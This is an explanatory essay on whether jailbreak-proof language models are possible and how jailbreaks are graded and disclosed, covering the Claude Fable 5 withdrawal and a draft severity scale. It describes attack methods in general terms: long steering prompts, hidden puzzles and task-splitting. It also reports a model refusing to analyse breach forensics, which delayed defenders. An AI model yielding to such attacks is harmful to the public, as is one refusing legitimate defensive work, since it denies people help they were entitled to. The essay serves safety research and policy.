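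Removal therefore looks most promising for narrow details that few people need and that are hard to derive, such as the exact steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and least promising for general skills that defenders and attackers share, such as finding flaws in software.

When legitimate experts need the dangerous details, confining that knowledge to removable parameters might make it fairly cheap to give verified users access. A single training run could produce both a complete model for vetted laboratories and a model without those parameters for everyone else.

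## Is a model that cannot be jailbroken possible in principle?

A model that refuses every request cannot be jailbroken, but it is useless, so the question is whether a model can resist every attacker and still be useful to honest people. Several papers prove that particular kinds of protection must fail, and a few prove limited guarantees. All of these proofs make assumptions that real models may not meet.

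### A prompt as evidence

In the best-known argument, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

*P* gives the probability of any sequence of sentences. *P*<sub>−</sub> writes as a malicious author might, and *P*<sub>+</sub> as a careful one. The weight *α* is the bad component's share before anyone has typed a prompt, and safety training makes it small. Each sentence gets a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

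- *α* is greater than zero.
- Whatever the prompt, the bad component's next sentence has an average score of at most *γ*, a negative number.
- In text that the bad component writes, each new sentence favours that component over the good one by more than *β* units of log-odds on average, however long the text already is.

Then for any *ε* > 0 there is a prompt of

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

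sentences after which the whole model's average score is below *γ* + *ε*. At that point the model behaves almost as badly as its bad component.

The proof works like Bayesian updating. After a prompt *s*, the weights of the two components depend on how probable each one made that prompt:

$$\frac{w_-(s)}{w_+(s)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

By the third assumption, the logarithm of the last ratio grows by more than *β* per sentence on average in text written by the bad component, so at least one text of *n* sentences must push it above *nβ*. Once the ratio is large enough to outweigh the bad component's small starting odds, nearly all the weight is on that component, which then supplies the next sentence.

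Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence adds one unit of log-odds in its favor. Since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, the two components have equal weight after about 14 sentences. The theorem guarantees an average score within 0.1 of *γ* after 18 sentences. If better training made the bad component another million times rarer, the attacker would need only about 14 more sentences.

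Other defences also lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but they don't make the attack impossible. The developer's opening instructions add to the required length roughly in proportion to how long they are. Picking the best of 100 candidate answers adds fewer than five sentences when *β* is 1. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more.

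Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody can extract the bad component of a real model, so they used a finetuned copy as a stand-in. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after roughly three sentences, about as their estimates of *α* and *β* predicted. But they tested attitudes, such as hostility to immigration, and expressing an attitude is much easier than giving correct instructions for making a weapon.

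### Is a non-zero probability enough?

The theorem applies when bad behaviour is a lasting mode that the text so far can reveal. A non-zero probability of the behaviour is not enough, though people often summarise the theorem that way. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, at random, whatever came before. No prompt can raise that probability, because earlier text provides no evidence about what comes next. An attacker could only keep trying, and would need about 700,000 sentences for an even chance of a harmful one.

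Real models seem to have such modes, since they tend to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. But training can weaken them, and Qi and colleagues did this by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In the theorem's terms, this makes harmful text weaker evidence that more will follow, which lowers *β* and may break the third assumption.

The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on what the model knows. A language model gives almost every string some probability, including a correct recipe it has never learned. But if the recipe has 500 tokens and the model has a one in ten chance of guessing each, its chance of producing the whole recipe is 10<sup>−500</sup>. A prompt could make such a model sound malicious without making it competent. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or successfully unlearning it, would therefore avoid the theorem's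 conclusion where it matters most.

The theorem also covers only the model itself. Fourteen sentences of openly malicious text might be easy for a separate classifier to block.

### Why imitation can survive safety training

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) make a statistical argument. They split a prompt into a concept (what it asks about) and a query (how it asks), and let the attacker change only the query. They assume the concept determines which answers are possible, while the query affects only how probable each one is.

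Their first theorem is about pretraining. If prompts about harmful concepts make up a share *h* of the training data, then

$$\text{average error on harmful prompts}\;\le\;\frac{\text{training error}+\varrho}{h}$$

The error is the distance between the model's answer probabilities and the true ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). *ϱ* shrinks as the training data grow. If the numerator is 0.01 and *h* is 5%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so the model has learned to imitate harmful answers fairly well. If *h* is 0.5%, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit for common kinds of harmful text, such as abuse, but perhaps not for rare details of pathogens.

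The second theorem is about the model after safety training. It assumes that harmful answers remain possible and that the attacker can shift the answer probabilities by a limited amount. A jailbreak succeeds if harmful answers together reach a small probability *p*. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

$$1-C\,\big(1-\Phi(a)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* grows with the attacker's reach and with the harmful share of all possible answers. *C* measures how strongly training has concentrated the model's answer probabilities in the safe region, compared with probabilities chosen at random.

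Suppose 300 of 1,000 possible answers are harmful and *p* is 10%. A model that assigned probabilities to answers at random would give the harmful ones about 30% in total, so it would almost certainly fail. But safety training is not random, and if it concentrates strongly enough on refusals, *C* becomes so large that the bound falls below zero and proves nothing. Su and colleagues state this condition, but it excludes much of what a developer is trying to achieve.

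Their point about the KL penalty in RLHF is more convincing. With this penalty, a finite reward can make a harmful answer much less likely, but it cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. For harmful prompts, they changed the penalty to compare the model with the starting model's answers to a safer version of the prompt. The average attack success rate on HarmBench (the share of test cases that got a harmful answer) fell from 42.0% to 37.0%. This modest gain shows that part of the problem comes from the choice of training objective.

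Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, extend this argument to models surrounded by filters with limited computing power. In their experiments, stronger filtering reduced the measured rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model. But they identified harm by keywords, so false positives alone could explain the plateau.

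In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) study small changes to a harmful request's numerical form inside the network that weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Some fixed parts of a standard network generally make such changes possible. The more flexible parts must then cancel this effect without worsening answers to harmless requests, which creates a conflict between safety and usefulness. The proof assumes that the network's calculations are smooth around the request, and it concerns eliminating these weaknesses completely. A developer might settle for making them too small to exploit, especially since users can send only whole tokens, not arbitrary numerical changes.

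*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the best result that any training method could reach for a given base model and reward. Such limits could help developers judge whether better training would still improve a model much.

### Can a filter always tell?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably judge outputs by their meaning, so a filter can't fully make up for an imperfect model. They begin with computer programs. A program that runs a long calculation and then deletes the user's files does harm only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can decide this for every possible calculation. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

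*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because real models have a maximum output length. The number of possible outputs is therefore finite, and a perfect filter exists in principle, if only as an impossibly large table. A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes can also make them extremely rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted text at an arbitrarily low rate. But finding that filter is difficult,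 and attackers do not keep to a fixed distribution.

If a monitor sees every action an AI agent is about to take and can block it, the monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. This does not help when the harmful act is giving someone dangerous text, because the monitor still has to judge what the text means.

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument also covers short outputs. Suppose a model can disguise its answer with any reversible transformation, and the user might know how to undo it. Any innocent-looking text could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that sees only the output must allow everything or block everything. A filter that also reads the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, has more information. But the request might contain a program too complicated for the filter to analyse, and blocking every such request would bring back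 the trade-off with false refusals.

### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what a filter can do in a reasonable amount of time. Its main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The proof constructs a model that has enough time to solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt and then obeys the harmful request inside. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones.

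This result formalizes Wei and colleagues' warning that a weak filter cannot protect a strong model. Its main limitation is that it shows only that some models defeat all fast filters. Ball and colleagues built their model to look for hidden puzzles, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that ordinary chatbots have this weakness.

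This theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. But a classifier that only allows or blocks text cannot write dangerous instructions, so it may be easier to make safe than a chatbot of similar ability. Their theorem about output filters does apply to filters stronger than the model, but it relies on an artificial kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise, whereas instructions for a weapon have to make sense to the person who uses them.

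Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, which Anthropic's linear probe already has in part.

### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A model that nobody can jailbreak could still help with serious misuse. Someone could divide a harmful task into questions that are each acceptable and combine the answers. This would not be a jailbreak, since every answer would follow the policy.

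Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this risk by how much an attacker learns. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question beforehand and *p*<sub>1</sub> is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Going from a 25% guess to 90% confidence gives a leakage of about 1.15. In tests on hazardous biology questions from WMDP, one small attacking model obtained an average leakage of 0.95 by splitting up questions and 0.43 with a standard automated jailbreak. Splitting also triggered fewer safety flags, 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

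The same paper offers a guarantee for systems that withhold answers at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage per question below a chosen limit. If the answers are suitably independent, the leakage from *k* questions is at most *k* times that limit. Suppose one answer could leak up to 1 unit and the developer wants no more than 0.5 in total over 100 questions. The limit per question is then 0.005, so the system can answer only one in 200 of the questions it protects this way. The guarantee also requires assumptions about what attackers already know and how many questions they can ask. The number of questions is hard to control if attackers can open new accounts.

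Glukhov and colleagues prove that any system with such a guarantee must limit what honest users can learn when they want the same information as an attacker. The problem resembles privacy protection, where removing names from a database does not stop someone from identifying people by combining the remaining details.

### Have today's models reached the trade-off?

Theory implies that perfect safety requires giving up some usefulness, but current models may be far from the point where improving one means reducing the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 models. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

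This seems to conflict with the strong correlation between safety and over-refusal that *Blind Refusal* cites. The two figures cover different models and tests, and the first is based on only 21 models, so it does not rule out a moderate correlation. But the model that does badly on both measures shows that extra refusals do not always make a model safer. The developer of such a model could improve its safety and reduce over-refusal at the same time.

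### Lessons from image recognition

Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier, since 2013. Su and colleagues describe the usual setting, in which the attacker may change the pixels only so slightly that a person would not notice. This limit makes it possible to prove that a defence works, because it defines exactly which altered images the defence must handle and the right answer stays the same. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat.

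Jailbreaks have no natural limit on how much the attacker can change the prompt. The attacker can rewrite the whole request in plain view, add pages of text or continue for many turns, and the rewriting may change what a good answer would be. Su and colleagues took their proof strategy from research on images, but had to assume a limit on how far a new query can move the model's output. A useful jailbreak must also produce a correct and detailed answer, whereas an attack on an image classifier only has to produce a wrong label. A chatbot can decline to answer, and its operator can ban the attacker.

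These differences affect the guarantees that researchers have carried over from images to text. In *randomised smoothing*, a defence classifies several randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If six copies all get the same verdict, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of that verdict on a random copy lies above 54%, so most random copies would probably get the same verdict. With five copies the lower limit is 48%, which is below the 50% needed to support that conclusion.

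*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) provides a general analysis of such defences and reports that its own version also works against adaptive attacks. But *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that guarantees of this type depend on the form of the attack. One earlier defence's guarantee requires the attack to be in a suffix that stops working when a few characters are changed. Another's requires the attack to be a single suffix of limited length. A request rewritten throughout in a literary style meets neither condition.

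*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends guarantees to whole conversations. Under a condition called safety persistence, the chance that a model stays safe for *k* turns is at least *b*<sup>k</sup>, where *b* is roughly the chance that it stays safe through one more turn. With *b* = 0.99, the guaranteed chance falls to about 82% after 20 turns and 37% after 100. Like the guarantees for single messages, this one covers only attackers whose changes stay within a set limit.

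### The missing theory of cost

The impossibility theorems for language models mostly show that a working jailbreak exists, and none shows how much work it must take at minimum to find one on an ordinary model. The amount of work matters because a system can be breakable in principle and still be useful, as encryption is when guessing the key would take far too long. Wolf and colleagues calculate how long a working prompt needs to be, not how hard it is to find. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the attacker's work is easy, but only because the model was built to make it easy.

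*Escaping Alignment* (2026) takes a first step towards a theory of how much effort a jailbreak takes. It uses a model from physics, in which attempts have to escape from traps, to describe how the attack success rate grows with repeated tries. Contrary to earlier work, it found that this growth does not follow a fixed power law, so forecasts that extend such a law from a few tries to many could be wrong. The theory can also be used to compare language models, though the paper tested it only on open-weight models of intermediate size.

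Repeated tries are only one way to attack a model. A proof that jailbreaks take too much time or money to find would have to cover every strategy an attacker could use, including ones nobody has invented. The figures testers have measured so far, in expert hours or dollars, apply only to the searches they ran.

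## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who should act on it?

Nobody has proved that a useful model can resist every attacker, so developers and governments have to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response. They had no agreed way to decide this in June 2026, when users lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks because of a dispute over one jailbreak.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

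Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, their method led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might be able to use) and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Within days, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

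The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and the company resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States. The US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

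On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic also agreed to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

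The dispute also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On 26 June, the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but it objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

### How dangerous was the Amazon jailbreak?

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. When it tested weaker models, many of them, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique only got through requests that were probably harmless and that the classifiers block as a safety margin.

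This is good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported but weaker evidence about the technique. A few examples of what a jailbreak can do may not include the worst, and a method that gets a model to find easy vulnerabilities might also work for hard ones. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but its published comparisons cover only the findings in Amazon's report. It is also unclear whether the weaker models searched the code from scratch or had help knowing where to look.

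The government acted on national-security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could get past the safeguards. It described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The two sides apparently had little evidence in common when the government issued the order.

The government's worry was reasonable given what it knew on 12 June. Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken the model within hours in single-turn conversations and within days in longer tasks where it acts as an agent. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, so the Institute's method was apparently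 not universal.

The remedy, an export order, is harder to defend because it restricts access by nationality, and a jailbreak works just as well for a US citizen. The order also cut off Mythos 5, whose users were vetted defenders with little need for a jailbreak.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no rate for variations on the technique, and the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong and the technique exposed nothing dangerous, the new classifier mainly allowed the model to return, while blocking more requests from ordinary programmers.

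CNAS takes no position on how severe the jailbreak was. It regards jailbreaks as unavoidable and blames the crisis on the lack of a standing process. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity before the government chooses a response. The Fable 5 dispute was largely about what other models could do, so a team ready to run that comparison might have narrowed the disagreement before anyone issued an order.

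### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What gives a high score | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
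| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how much hacking expertise the output replaces, while ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. If a jailbroken model produces many possible attacks and only a few work, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick the ones that work.

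The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors may raise it, for example when the jailbreak has already revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software or when no fix will be possible for a long time. SecurityBrief UK describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

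One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool used by many Java programs. When it was disclosed in December 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gave it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024). If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output from a jailbroken model today would provide no capability gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. Scoring stops when the gain is zero, so the jailbreak would get CJS-0.

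FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS, 2023) uses a base score for the qualities of a flaw that stay constant and measures changing threats separately, whereas the CJS scale combines both in one number. A secret jailbreak could go up a level when someone posts it online, then fall to zero when a new public tool offers the same help. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

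### Who sets the baseline?

The baseline moved sharply in September 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic assessed GLM-5.3, a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyber exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

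A jailbreak of Fable 5 that offers only what GLM-5.3 already provides should now score near zero. This makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first, since fixing that jailbreak would not stop anyone who can use GLM-5.3. But the total danger has gone up, so falling CJS scores would not mean that the public is safer.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against other models can also become circular. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and each model has a jailbreak. If the assessor counts the other jailbroken model as an available tool, both jailbreaks score zero, because fixing only one would achieve nothing. Neither company then has a reason to act, even though fixing both would remove the dangerous ability. A better baseline would leave out abilities that are available only through another unfixed jailbreak.

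"Available" is ambiguous in another way. A large open-weight model is free to download but may need expensive hardware and some skill to run, whereas anyone can open a chatbot. So a jailbreak might help a teenager a great deal and a skilled criminal group not at all. The draft gives more weight to help for experts, which suits the most serious attacks but could underrate the harm done by large numbers of beginners.

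### Should the scores be added?

Adding scores looks crude, but there is a good argument for it. Suppose the expected harm *H* from a jailbreak is the product of four factors, namely the extra harm per successful use (*G*), the number of tasks it works on (*B*), the share of attackers who can make it work (*W*) and the number who can obtain it (*D*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

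$$H=G\cdot B\cdot W\cdot D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log H=\log G+\log B+\log W+\log D$$

Adding the points is correct if each extra point, on any axis, multiplies the harm by the same amount. Anthropic describes its levels as logarithmic in spirit, but it has not shown that a point of discoverability increases harm as much as a point of capability gain.

If each axis is scored from 0 to 4, two very different jailbreaks can both total 8. One gives experts powerful help on many tasks but is hard to use and secret, so its scores, in the order of the table, are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The other gives slight help on a few tasks but is easy to use and well known, so its scores are 1, 1, 3 and 3. If the first jailbreak leaks, its total rises to 12, while further publicity can raise the second only to 9. A developer should probably fix the first one sooner.

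CVSS 4.0 instead groups about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). Four axes with five possible scores each give only 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 combinations, so experts could directly rank a good sample of them and check whether the summed scores produce the same order.

The draft also has no separate axis for how many companies' models a technique works on. An earlier scoring system, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, makes this one of its main measures, on the grounds that a method that works on ten models is far more dangerous than one that works on only one. CNAS would also rate a jailbreak's *depth*, meaning whether it works for only a single message, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent.

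In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating. It is based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria are close to those in Anthropic's earlier draft, so the industry seems to be settling on what to measure, even if not on how to combine the measurements.

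### Should developers grade themselves?

A developer has the best information about a jailbreak of its own model. It can see what its classifiers were supposed to block, whether other users have tried the same technique and what the model can do without safeguards. But it also has the most to lose if the jailbreak is rated severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast about surviving outside tests, which gives them a reason to understate what a tester finds. Companies also grade jailbreaks by unpublished and inconsistent rules, so one may give a jailbreak its top severity rating while another barely responds.

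In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had the models and staff to run the relevant comparison, but it was judging a jailbreak of its own flagship product while that product was off the market. Its verdict may well be right, but outsiders would have had more reason to accept it if someone else had reproduced the comparison and published the result.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders could overrule the expert, but each override would appear in published statistics, so a company that often rated jailbreaks too low would damage its reputation. Outside testing offers another check. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares companies' safeguards under identical conditions, which no company can do credibly for its competitors.

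OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees US brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could stop one company from grading more leniently than the rest. It would do less to counter an interest that all its members share, such as avoiding another export order.

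Governments also have a stake in how a jailbreak is graded. Officials would take much of the blame for an attack they failed to prevent, but little for the work that people could not do while a model was unavailable.

### From a score to a decision

A severity level does not determine what anyone should do. The CVSS guide itself warns that a base score measures severity, not risk. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two other systems that security teams use alongside CVSS. One estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and the other leads an organisation through a series of questions to a decision.

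For a model that is already in public use, the immediate choice is whether to suspend it during the investigation. Let *p* be the probability that the jailbreak gives attackers serious new help, *h* the expected harm per day if it does, and *c* the daily cost of taking the model away. Suspension is worthwhile when

$$p\cdot h>c$$

Suppose *h* is $100 million and *c* is $1 million. At *p* = 2%, the expected harm is $2 million a day, so the developer should suspend the model. If a quick comparison with other models reduces *p* to 0.5%, the expected harm falls to $500,000 a day, so the developer should keep the model running. Real values of *h* are very hard to estimate, but the example shows why a fast, trusted test can be so valuable.

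The cost *c* includes security work that the model would have done. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that when attackers breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. Suspending a model completely would similarly delay every defender who relies on it.

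Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. The draft scale sets no level at which a government should restrict a model. CNAS suggests responses ranging from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. It adds that the government can help likely targets strengthen their systems, which would still be useful if attackers switched to another model.

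### What attackers do in practice

The best public evidence on real misuse comes from prompt logs and other files that hackers accidentally exposed online. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied such files, many of them from machines running the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models.

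Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports finding no sophisticated encoding or similar trickery. Usually, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some attackers split a harmful project across several sessions. When models did refuse, it made little difference. One attacker switched to an unrestricted model, and another met resistance only after the model had built the basic tool.

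Refusal training cannot easily counter these claims, because honest security consultants make them too. Verified access addresses the problem more directly, though it does nothing about unrestricted models.

The logs cannot show how often safeguards work. Talos saw only attackers careless enough to leave files exposed, and someone who gives up after a refusal may leave little to find. More careful groups might use more advanced jailbreaks and hide them better. The study is still strong evidence that many attackers don't need the elaborate methods researchers test.

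Attackers' results depended heavily on their skill. Beginners could produce malicious tools that technically worked, but the tools were limited and the beginners struggled to improve them. Advanced users built highly effective systems. This supports the CJS scale's emphasis on help for experts and suggests that the same jailbreak could deserve different capability scores depending on who is likely to use it.

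Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* analyses files from an intrusion into organisations linked to the Mexican government. The attackers repeatedly tried to jailbreak Claude, used it at several stages and collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. The files show that AI was part of the operation, but not how much the attackers could have stolen without it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

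### How researchers report jailbreaks

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak often has no good place to report it. Good reporting channels are needed even for the best-protected models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak has gotten it to help with cyberattacks.

Researchers found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must first be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report by rules the participant has not seen, and the participant may not discuss the findings elsewhere without the company's consent. These agreements do not clearly allow participants to warn a second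 company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure after the June suspension, because the company's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed.

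Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments support them, at least for attacks of a known kind. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

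Part of the reason may be legal. A company's record of a danger could later help someone prove negligence, so the company may prefer not to acknowledge the report. Researchers run a risk too, since looking for harmful answers breaks most companies' usage rules. Many security programmes offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them.

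Companies can also warn one another about jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists them among the weaknesses that its members share information about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use this channel, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a report to one company reaches the others.

### Should researchers publish?

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it gives attackers a working tool. Even after a fix, the details may help them find a variation that the fix doesn't block. Publication is riskiest when the technique also works on open-weight models, which developers cannot patch after release.

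Keeping a jailbreak secret permanently is also risky. Other developers may leave the same weakness open, and the public has to rely on the company's account of how serious it was. Researchers who feel ignored may publish their findings anyway to get attention or force a quick fix, and malicious ones may sell them. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug-bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

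In software security, the usual compromise is *coordinated disclosure*, in which a researcher tells the affected companies privately, gives them a few months to fix the flaw and then publishes. The waiting period could often be shorter for a hosted model, because a fix reaches every user at once, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. But a new classifier may block only the known forms of a jailbreak, while a developer can usually test whether a patch closes a particular software flaw. Researchers therefore have a reason to publish less detail about jailbreaks, even after a fix.

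Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or the waiting period has ended. They also want exceptions for notifying governments and other affected companies. This approach would give the public much of the benefit of disclosure while giving attackers little they could use directly.

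In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports year-round, grade them by one standard, alert every affected developer at the same time and publish how long each takes to respond. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to respond.
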